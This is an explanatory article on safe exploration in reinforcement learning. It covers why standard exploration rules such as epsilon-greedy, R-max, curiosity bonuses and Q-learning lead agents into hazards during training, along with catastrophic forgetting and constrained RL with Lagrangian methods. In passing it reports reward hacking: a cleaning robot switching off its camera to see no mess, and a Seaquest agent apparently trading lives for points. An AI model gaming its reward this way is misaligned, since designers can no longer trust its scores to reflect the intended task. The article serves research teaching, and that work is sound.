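# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: why agents act unsafely during training

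## Learning by trial and error, and the harm it can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After each action it receives a number that rates the result, and it changes its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and others control robots. But during training, a program has not yet learned which of its actions are dangerous, and when it controls something real, some of its attempts can wreck the equipment or hurt a bystander. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the program learn what it needs to learn without causing such harm in the process.

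### A helicopter learning to hover

A small robot helicopter that must learn to hover has long been a test case in this field. The control program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*, including the rotors, the air, the ground and anyone standing nearby. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, which for the helicopter means its position, tilt and speed. The agent picks an *action*, a setting of the controls. The state then changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which might be near zero while the helicopter holds still at the right height, negative when it drifts, and very negative when it crashes. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and learning means changing that policy. Training is normally divided into *episodes*, each a single flight from take-off until the helicopter lands, crashes or runs out of time, after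 which everything is reset.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a table of probabilities that gives, for each state and action, the chance of ending up in each possible next state. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle those chances, however the helicopter came to be where it is. The agent does not have the table. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

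r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

An agent that always repeated whatever had worked best so far would soon stop improving. For example, say the helicopter's present policy scores 5 points a flight, with some wobble, and there are 100 flights left. The agent estimates that an untried control setting has a one in five chance of scoring 10 points a flight and a four in five chance of scoring only 2. The average is 3.6, so the new setting looks worse. But never trying it yields 500 points, while trying it once and then keeping the better setting yields about 598 on average, because the trial loses at most 3 points and may lead to a gain of 5 on every flight. *Exploration* is taking an action that looks worse in order to learn from it, and *exploitation* is using what the agent already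 knows. Every reinforcement learner has to trade one off against the other.

This calculation assumes, however, that a bad trial means only one poor flight. If it instead means a crash that destroys the only helicopter, the agent earns no more points, and the trial's expected total is 200, compared with 500 without the trial. If the 80% chance of a bad outcome is split between a poor flight and a crash, an agent that maximizes only its expected total should still take the trial as long as the risk of a crash is below about 20%. Most helicopter owners would want a much lower limit, and the calculation also leaves out harm to anyone on the ground.

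Adding such a term, or raising the penalty for crashing, moves the threshold, but the agent still needs an estimate of the odds, which it doesn't have at the start of learning. It learns from the penalty only by crashing. García and Fernández (2012) explain in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random, with no prior knowledge of the task, has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

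### What safe exploration asks for

People learning to fly model helicopters explore more carefully than an agent that learns by unrestricted trial and error. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a novice pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, puts it straight down again, and repeats this a few times before going slightly higher. The novice also tries the roll, pitch and rudder controls, but always low enough that cutting the power would still end in a safe landing, so the many mistakes made along the way do little harm.

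*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that presents a set of small test environments, defines safe exploration as the problem of building agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. A learning agent goes through a long series of policies, π₁, π₂, …, π_N, each a revision of the one before, and it must act on each one to gather the experience that improves the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims mostly to make π_N good, whereas safe exploration requires every policy in the series to be acceptable, including π₁, which the agent follows when it knows least.

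*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent, exact definition of safe exploration. It measures performance by *regret*, the reward the agent loses by learning instead of acting well from the start. It adds up regret over all episodes, so many good later episodes can make up for a bad early one. For safety, it requires the policy used in each episode to keep its expected harm under a fixed limit, no matter how safe the other episodes are. The agent may therefore perform poorly while it learns, as long as it stays within that limit in every episode.

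Safety has to be defined for policies, because marking some states or actions as forbidden can't always separate safe policies from unsafe ones. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, but differ in how often they take it. If an action has a 10% risk of leaving the agent permanently stuck, a policy that takes it once may be tolerable, but one that takes it twenty times has about a 12% chance of avoiding that outcome.

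In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) observed that much recent work had produced algorithms whose policies were safe after training, but that safety during training remained an open problem. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi and colleagues (2023) ran three established algorithms on simulated robots with a safety limit. Two of the algorithms included mechanisms for respecting such a limit. All three learned the task but broke the limit repeatedly, especially early in training. They kept breaking it after learning had levelled off, so in this case the finished policies were unsafe too.

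There is no obvious way to skip the dangerous period when an agent is only partly trained. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent that collects its own data has to act on half-trained policies, and that these policies must stay out of catastrophic regions. Yet evaluations usually leave out how these policies perform. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) notes that the organisers of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which included a helicopter task, judged performance after the learning phase. Entrants were penalised heavily for a crash in a scored flight but could crash a hundred times in practice without affecting their result.

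Failures of safe exploration are easy to confuse with failures caused by a wrong reward function. If designers reward a helicopter for low vertical speed and it learns to sit on the ground, the fault is in the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) in effect offers a test for telling the two apart, by asking whether the harm would still happen if the agent had learned everything there was to learn. With a wrong reward function it would, since more knowledge only makes the agent better at collecting the wrong reward. In a failure of safe exploration, the objective is right and an agent with correct beliefs would have behaved well. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot switches off its own camera so that it finds no mess, it is exploiting its reward function. If it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways of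 mopping, it has not yet learned that this is dangerous. Leike and colleagues build the same distinction into their safe exploration test, in which a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island. They judge the robot by the same reward it sees, so any failure comes from the learning and not from the goal.

The other related failure occurs after deployment. A helicopter that learned to hover in still air may crash in its first strong gust because the conditions differ from those it trained in. Amodei and colleagues group this problem, called *distributional shift*, with safe exploration because both involve acting on insufficient knowledge. The two differ in when they occur, but the distinction blurs when an agent keeps learning after deployment, because it is then still exploring.

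### What makes a mistake serious

Exploration consists largely of mistakes, so a method that prevented them all would also prevent learning. Most mistakes are harmless, and how serious one is depends partly on whether the agent can recover from it. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that in an *ergodic* environment, where every state can be reached from every other, an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The environment in their robot helicopter example is not ergodic, because the helicopter cannot get up on its own after crashing.

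Damage may also become unavoidable well before it is visible. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which burning more fuel gives more power but can cause "humming" in the combustion chamber that damages the machine. Fuel is set on a scale from 0 to 1, and the controller can change it by only 0.05 per step. Whenever fuel is above one half, the humming amplifies itself. By their formula, a turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1 earns an excellent reward of about 3.2, while damage means a reward below −1. Yet damage is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts fuel at every step from then on, the humming grows almost ninefold and the reward drops below −1 on the sixth step. No other sequence of actions does better. An agent that watches only its current reward would not detect the danger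 until it was too late to prevent the damage.

Irreversibility alone, however, does not determine whether an action is unsafe. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei cite a 2014 survey by Pecka and Svoboda and argue that a rule against irreversible actions would exclude good ones too. It also matters who bears the damage. García and Fernández, in their helicopter paper, define an error state as one that brings damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or any external entity. Including external entities matters because a helicopter's owner can accept a few wrecks to get a good controller, but cannot accept that risk on behalf of the people below. Ray and colleagues extend the concern beyond machines that move. An agent that manages a power grid could damage infrastructure other people depend on, and one that answers medical questions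 could mislead somebody in an emergency.

Harm done during training may also be irreversible. Pecka's thesis proposal *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that common algorithms assume, sometimes implicitly, that the environment is ergodic or at least "restartable". But in field robotics, nobody can replace the robot every time it does something deadly.

Training in episodes hides these problems. When the robot's waterproofing fails on Leike and colleagues' island, the episode ends and the next one begins with a dry, working robot. The agent loses only the reward it could still have earned in that episode. Harm to others is also missing unless the designers simulated them. Resets carry no penalty, so experiments don't record how many an agent used. Suppose a helicopter crashes 100 times in its first 10,000 simulated flights and never again. Those crashes would appear on a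 chart of average reward as an early dip that is easy to overlook, but in real flights they would mean the loss of 100 helicopters.

Resets are still useful. Ray and colleagues credit simulators with most of the successes of reinforcement learning because agents in them can try things without meaningful consequences. But they recommend that researchers score everything an agent does during training, as well as its behavior in separate tests afterwards. Otherwise, an algorithm that explores recklessly can look the same as one that explores carefully.

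### Where the term comes from

The problem's usual name, safe exploration, comes from the 2008 turbine paper. Hans and colleagues worked at Siemens and wanted to use learning agents on industrial production plants. Earlier research had dealt with risk in reinforcement learning, but by their account it either assumed that the system's dynamics were already known or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. The only exception they found relied on a teacher who already acted safely.

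In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel brought the problem into the general theory of MDPs and complained that most existing exploration algorithms ignored safety completely. Surveys by Pecka and Svoboda in 2014 and García and Fernández in 2015 followed. The 2015 survey defines safe reinforcement learning broadly, as learning in problems where safety matters during learning, deployment or both, so safe exploration is the part that concerns safety during learning. Until then, most work on the subject was in robotics and control engineering.

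*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written mostly by researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, brought safe exploration to a different readership. It listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed AI systems. The other four were negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, and the researchers thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five. People have since disputed whether it belongs on a list of alignment problems at all. The practical aim has stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated test environments, illustrates it with the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

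A learner without prior knowledge finds out what is bad by running into it, so safe exploration can sound like a contradiction. Amodei and colleagues respond with the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Both purchases are exploration and yield information, but the buyer needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

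Engineers can build some safety knowledge into a robot helicopter by hand. Amodei and colleagues describe a rule that overrides the agent's policy and spins the propellers to gain height whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. They argue that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent could bring down a power grid or fail at a search-and-rescue operation in too many ways for anyone to list beforehand.

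## Why standard exploration methods take no account of danger

An exploration rule determines when an agent tries something other than the action that looks best, and what it tries instead. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that two common rules, epsilon-greedy and R-max, make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Epsilon-greedy explores by choosing actions at random, and R-max treats anything unexplored as if it were good. The other standard rules rely on estimates of reward, measures of how familiar a state is, or chance, so they also fail to distinguish an untried action that could kill someone from one that could not.

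### Random moves beside a cliff

Under *epsilon-greedy exploration*, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Suppose an agent on a grid has to walk along the top of a cliff. It can move in four directions, and moving down is fatal. With ε = 0.1, it makes a random move on one step in ten, and a quarter of those moves go over the edge, so each step beside the cliff carries a 2.5% risk. If a crossing takes ten such steps, the agent dies on about 22% of crossings (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Over ten crossings, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%.

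Learning does not reduce this risk, because the random choice does not depend on the agent's estimates. Even after a thousand falls, with an accurate estimate of how bad the downward move is, the agent still makes that move on 2.5% of its steps along the edge. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the risk per step to 0.25%, but the agent also tries new things less often. A quarter of the random moves beside the cliff are still fatal, and after a hundred crossings the chance of a fall is back at 92%. Designers often start with a high ε and lower it as training goes on, so most of the random moves happen when the agent knows least.

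In *Boltzmann* exploration, also known as softmax, the agent picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is its estimate of the return that follows the action, and the "temperature" τ sets how much differences between estimates matter. Suppose τ is 10 and the agent, new to the cliff, estimates a return of zero for all four moves. It steps off with a probability of one in four. Once its estimate for the downward move has dropped to −50, that probability is about 0.2%. Boltzmann exploration can therefore make repeat accidents much rarer than epsilon-greedy does, but it does not protect against the first. Leike and colleagues note that both rules rely on random actions, which do not guarantee safety.

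An *entropy bonus* makes randomness part of the training objective. Algorithms that adjust a policy directly often add a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward. The entropy is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. For four equally likely moves it is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the policy rules out the fatal move and chooses evenly among the other three, entropy drops to ln 3, or about 1.10. So the agent gets a slightly larger bonus if it sometimes makes the fatal move. Designers use the bonus to stop a policy from settling on one action too early, and a penalty the agent has already learned will usually outweigh it.

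### Why a larger penalty does not prevent the first fall

Raising the penalty for a fall does not help prevent the first fall, because the agent learns of the penalty only by falling. If two agents start with the same estimates and make the same random choices, they will first fall on the same step, even if the penalty is 100 for one and a million for the other. They receive the same rewards until then, so they behave identically.

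An agent may be able to avoid a danger without having met exactly the same one before. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Trial without Error* that a *model-free* agent, which learns how good actions are without learning how the environment works, may avoid a catastrophic action after trying only a similar one. A neural network may apply what it learned at one cliff to another that looks similar, and an agent built on a language model starts with a good deal of knowledge about danger from written text. In both cases, though, the information comes from earlier experience or text rather than from the size of the penalty.

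The size of the penalty matters after the first fall, but in practice it can be limited. When Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Space Invaders, their algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1 to keep learning stable, so no single penalty could outweigh the points the agent could win over a whole game.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Even an agent that has learned about the cliff may walk too close to it, depending on how it calculates its estimates. Two classic algorithms differ on exactly this point. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step both move that estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, and the estimated value of the next state, s′:

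Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all possible next actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning values the path the agent would follow if it never made a random move. Sarsa values the path it really follows, slips included.

In the standard version of the cliff problem, the agent loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. With ε = 0.1 and ten steps along the edge, the 22% chance of a fall lowers the score by about 22 points per crossing on average, plus the points lost on the extra steps after restarting. Walking one row further from the edge adds two steps, and so loses two points, but a single random move can no longer take the agent over. Sarsa learns this detour because its estimates include the 22-point loss. Q-learning's estimates leave it out, so the edge path scores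 two points better and the agent keeps taking it and falling.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reports a comparison at this ε. Q-learning did badly when measured by the policy it was actually following, while Expected Sarsa, a variant that averages over the possible next actions, soon avoided the cliff. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the same contrast at ε = 0.3, where Sarsa kept a safe distance and Q-learning did not. That simulation used the highest possible learning rate because the effect was less robust at lower ones. *On-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they are following, are not the only ones that keep away from the cliff. G-learning, introduced in *Taming the Noise*, also preferred routes far from the cliff early in training, although it is *off-policy* like Q-learning,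 meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one it follows.

Sarsa takes the detour only while the agent still makes random moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa's estimates converge to the optimal ones if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. The agent then takes the edge path too, which is safe because it no longer moves at random. During training, however, Sarsa avoids the edge only because falls lower its expected reward. If the edge path saved 40 points instead of two, Sarsa would learn to take it despite the 22% chance of a fall. Sarsa also learns about the cliff by falling off it, as Q-learning does.

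Leike and colleagues built a small environment, *whisky and gold*, in which the only problem comes from the agent's random actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. It can first drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5 points, but the whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9. After that, only about a third of its moves go the way it intends (10% by choice, and a quarter of the remaining 90% by luck), so it wanders around, losing a point per step.

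They tested this on Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. With its Q-learning update rule, Rainbow drank the whisky. It calculated that the best course after drinking was still to walk straight to the gold, so the whisky was worth 5 extra points. When the researchers swapped in Sarsa's update rule and changed nothing else, the agent learned to walk around the flask. For these tests they had switched off one of Rainbow's usual features, which sums the actual rewards over several steps before adding an estimate of the rest. When the agent summed rewards over three steps, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards already included the effect of its staggering. The failure therefore occurs mainly with pure Q-learning, and less with the versions that engineers often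 use.

### Optimism about the unknown

Exploring by random moves is slow, and much of the theory of reinforcement learning concerns a faster method, in which the agent assumes that anything unfamiliar is good and tries it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) justified this method formally with *R-max*, an algorithm in which the agent keeps a complete model of its environment. Until the agent has tried an action often enough in a given state, it assumes that the action gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives that reward forever. The agent plans the best route through this model and follows it. Either the route is close to optimal, or it leads to something unfamiliar and the agent learns from it. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of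 the problem.

To an agent near an unexplored cliff, stepping off therefore looks like the best possible action, and it still looks good after the first fall. The agent corrects the immediate reward after one trial, but it corrects its estimate of where the action leads only after recording enough outcomes. Until then, its model still has the fall leading to the imaginary state. With a planning horizon of ten steps, a fall that earns no reward appears to be followed by nine steps of maximum reward, which is hard for any real path to beat. For ten states, a ten-step horizon and an allowed error of a tenth of the maximum reward, the proof requires 64 billion recorded outcomes. Practical versions require far fewer, but if they require more than one, the agent has to repeat the fall.

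Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which every action but one leads somewhere very bad. They observe that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right action, so it has to try the others and compare. They therefore acknowledge that their results are mainly of interest in ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent. Theorists have since proved a more general result about agents that try everything where mistakes can be permanent.

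*Upper confidence bound* methods are a milder form of optimism. For each action the agent keeps the average reward so far and the number of trials n, and at round t it picks the action with the highest value of

average + √(2 ln t / n)

The second term is large for actions with few trials. The method begins by trying every action once, which is unsafe if any action can be fatal. It also goes back to actions that have only ever gone badly. If one action always gives a reward of 0.9 and the other always gives 0, the agent picks the second seven times in the first hundred rounds. This is acceptable for a website choosing between two advertisements, because it guards against bad luck in the early trials, but for a helicopter it could mean seven crashes. An agent could instead treat uncertainty as a warning and rank its actions by the average *minus* the second term, which would steer it away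 from actions that might turn out badly.

### Curiosity and the dancing skulls

In large environments, keeping a full model is impractical, so designers often add a *curiosity bonus* to the reward. In its simplest form, the agent counts its visits to each state and receives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails in video games, where the exact same screen rarely appears twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, instead measured novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is small for familiar screens and large for new ones.

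The method raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. In one episode that the researchers plotted, many of the spikes in the bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

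Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones. If they are right, avoiding a hazard makes it more attractive, because the hazard stays unfamiliar and the bonus there remains high while it wears off everywhere else.

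The researchers also removed part of the penalty for dying. Normally, "game over" cuts off all future reward. They argued that this could make a curious agent too averse to risk, whereas a human player will attempt a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room and just start again if it fails. They therefore let the agent's expected curiosity bonus continue past the end of each game, and the agent explored more rooms. Their argument is a good one for simulated environments. A physical robot trained with the same setting would lose none of its expected curiosity bonus by destroying itself, although it would still lose the future reward from its main task.

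### Coherent exploration

Optimism and curiosity can keep an agent heading towards the same unfamiliar place for many steps. Amodei and colleagues worried that exploring with one coherent policy for a long time could be even more dangerous than making random moves, since a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method of this kind. The agent has several sets of value estimates, ten in the Atari experiments, which differ where it has little experience. At the start of each episode it picks one set at random and acts on it until the episode ends. Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of states with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. An agent that explores by uncoordinated random moves rarely gets far, because each wrong move undoes a right one. By their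 lower bound, a chain of 31 states would take such an agent more than a million episodes on average. The bootstrapped agent did well on long chains because it needed only one set of estimates to favour the far end, and when it picked that set, it walked all the way there.

The concern raised by Amodei and colleagues makes sense if a hazard replaces the reward at the end of the chain. An agent that explores by random moves is unlikely to get that far, while one that explores coherently reaches the hazard within a few episodes. Beside the cliff, the random explorer is in more danger, because the hazard is one wrong step from a good path, and an agent that commits to a path and makes no random moves does not step off it by accident. Osband and colleagues also expect that agents exploring by random moves would be hopeless at a game that gave a small immediate reward for dying, just as they are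 on long chains. Amodei and colleagues offered their concern as a possibility and ran no experiment, and it seems right mainly for hazards that take a long series of deliberate steps to reach.

### A robot on an island

Leike and colleagues used their *island navigation* test to measure how much harm standard exploration does in a simple task. The robot moves on a grid no larger than ten cells by ten, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing one for every step. At every step, the environment also supplies the robot's distance, in cells, from the nearest water. The robot is supposed to reach the goal while keeping that distance above zero at all times, including during training.

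The researchers trained two deep learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, on the task, each for one million steps with 20 random seeds. Rainbow explored by epsilon-greedy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps, so its first moves were entirely random. A2C adjusts its policy directly and explores through an entropy bonus. Because A2C sometimes lost its randomness early and stopped exploring, the researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs and averaged the remaining 15.

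Both agents solved the task, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. They ignored the side information, as the researchers expected, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling a safety constraint alongside the reward. The experiment shows that a warning signal helps little if the exploration rule can't use it, but not whether a distance reading would help an agent built to use one. The environment is also about as easy as such tests get, with four moves, one kind of hazard and a short path to the goal.

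Rainbow and A2C are now old, and many later algorithms use a separate safety signal. Robot simulations by Wachi and colleagues showed that this alone was not enough.

### Forgetting catastrophes

An agent that stores its estimates in a neural network may keep falling even after it has learned from a hundred falls. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that such agents tend to keep repeating the same disaster, and named the problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

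The cause is how a DQN trains. It stores recent experiences in a *replay buffer* and adjusts its network on samples from it. Early in training, the buffer contains many falls, so the network learns low values for the edge. As the policy improves, the agent stops falling, and safe experiences replace the old falls in the buffer. But the network uses the same weights for every state, so further training on safe states also changes its estimates for the edge, and no data remain to correct them. Eventually the estimated value of going to the edge rises enough that the agent falls again. A table of values doesn't have this problem, because the entry for the edge stays the same until the agent returns there. Keeping every experience in the buffer would not solve the problem, since falls would make up a smaller and smaller share of the samples.

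Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adventure Seeker*, a game simple enough to solve by hand. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 to the left or right each turn. The reward equals the player's height, and a player who passes 1 falls off. The player should climb to just below the top and then turn back. A DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. The reward keeps rising until the last safe step, so the agent cannot tell from the reward on the slope that a drop lies ahead. They compare this to a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN also kept failing, and its rate of catastrophes settled at a constant level.

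Saunders and colleagues later found the same pattern under heavy penalties. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, and penalized it by more than the agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became rarer, but their rate did not appear to be falling toward zero, and the same was true in the two other games they tried. To find out why, they counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still tried to move its paddle near the bottom while a separate program blocked the attempts.

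| Agent's choice of action | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, which strongly suggests that forgetting was the cause. During continued training, the probability that the policy assigned to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3. Switching off learning is not a solution for an agent that still needs to learn.

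As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear*, a second network that only predicts danger. The last few states before each catastrophe go into a permanent danger buffer, and states further from a catastrophe go into a safe one. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, so danger states remain half of its training data however rare catastrophes become. Its output F(s) estimates the probability that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. The method subtracts λF(s) from the main network's target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that this sacrifices little reward if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1, if that policy enters the zone with probability at most p, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λp.

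In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole was harder. When the danger buffer held only the last five states before a failure, some runs still failed often, because by then it was already too late to save the pole. Widening the window to 20 states worked much better. Replaying old catastrophes to the main network more often, without adding a second network, did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

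Intrinsic fear had mixed results on Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids the agent scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest it scored higher but died about as often as before, and the researchers suspected that it had found a way to trade lives for points. The method also needs someone who can recognise a catastrophe after it happens, and the agent has to cause some catastrophes before it can learn to avoid repeating them.

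## The view that safety means keeping stated constraints throughout training

Heavier penalties and intrinsic fear both require designers to decide how much reward the agent should lose for a catastrophe. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed that designers instead set a limit on acceptable harm, separate from the reward, and have the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. They wanted this approach, *constrained reinforcement learning*, to become the standard way to formulate the safe exploration problem. Most research on safe reinforcement learning now uses some version of it, although the usual algorithms tend to exceed their limits during training.

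### A limit instead of a price

OpenAI explained constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

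Designers who know what collision rate they will accept still cannot calculate which penalty will produce it, so they have to train an agent to find out. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe area narrower than that circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but committed massive safety violations. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. A usable weight, if there was one, lay between 1 and 5, and on a real robot every wrong guess would have meant another unsafe training run.

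Ray and colleagues also argue that limits fit how engineers already handle safety, by identifying hazards and keeping a system away from them. Safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement has no practical use, and a limit, unlike a penalty, specifies that point. Limits may also carry over between tasks. A reward for assembling one product gives little guidance on assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

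Limiting harm separately from reward also makes algorithms easier to compare. If reward and harm are combined into one score, a fast, reckless agent can get the same score as a slow, careful one. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, then compare the rest by reward and by the harm they did in training.

### The constrained Markov decision process

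A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is an MDP with a second number attached to each step. Besides the reward r, the agent receives a cost c, which might be 1 when it does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit that the designers choose. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

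Because J_c is an average, this form of limit permits rare disasters. Suppose d is 25 and a policy incurs no cost in 39 out of 40 episodes but a cost of 1,000 in the other. Its average cost is 25, so it satisfies the limit. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of a bad episode. If it allows at most a 1% chance of a cost of 100 or more, this policy fails, because its chance is 2.5%. Designers can also limit the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. For this policy, the average over the worst 5% is 500. The strictest kind of limit applies at every step, for example by requiring a robot to stay at least a metre from the nearest person.

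Designers must also decide whether the limit applies only to the final policy or to every policy used in training, as safe exploration requires. The CMDP definition allows either, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it defines which policies are acceptable but not how to use only those policies during training. Many CMDP algorithms guarantee only that the final policy meets the limit.

### How the Lagrangian method works

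The *Lagrangian method* is the most common way to solve a CMDP. It turns the limit back into a price, but one that changes during training. The agent tries to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, where the weight λ normally starts at zero. It runs its present policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm measures the average cost. The algorithm then improves the policy using the present λ, and updates λ itself by

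λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

where α is a step size. With d = 25, a measured cost of 80 and α = 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × 55 = 0.55. If the cost falls to 30, the next rise is only 0.05, and if it falls to zero, the weight drops by 0.25.

When λ starts at zero, the agent has to exceed the limit before it can learn to respect it. Until the measured cost first exceeds 25, the term in brackets is zero or negative. The weight can't go below zero, so it stays there, and the agent trains exactly as it would with no safety limit. The first penalty may also be too small to change much. Suppose the agent would behave safely at a weight of 2.2, and its cost stays at 80 until then. Reaching that weight takes four updates. With 30 episodes per update, the batch size Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots, the agent takes about 9,600 unsafe steps over those 120 episodes, when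 the limit allowed 3,000.

Starting with a high weight avoids this. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial weight of 1,000 on their simplest robot, which then kept within its limit but could earn much less reward. They also argue that a high starting weight does not protect the agent later in training, because the weight falls while the agent behaves safely, and the agent may then learn something new and dangerous. In a run with an initial weight of zero, their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its unsafe behavior then increased faster than the weight could adjust.

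Researchers have tried to make the weight respond sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian* methods add a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy training, points out that this penalty takes effect before the agent reaches the limit, once the cost comes within λ/ρ of it, where ρ sets the penalty's strength. With a limit of 25, λ = 2 and ρ = 0.4, the penalty begins at a cost of 20. But if λ is still zero before the first violation, the margin is also zero, and the agent gets no early warning when it most needs one.

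Another approach, borrowed from industrial control, uses a *PID* controller to adjust the weight according to the present violation, the accumulated past violations and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares this with the plain method and with a newer controller, ADRC, in a task where a simulated car has to press buttons. The violation rate during training was about 90% for the plain method, 85% for PID and 50% for ADRC. In a second task, where the car drives in a circle, the rates were 47%, 53% and 21%. ADRC is clearly an improvement, but a car that breaks its limit for half of its training is not exploring safely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the weight is still adapting, and that physical systems often need other safeguards.

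### Limiting each update

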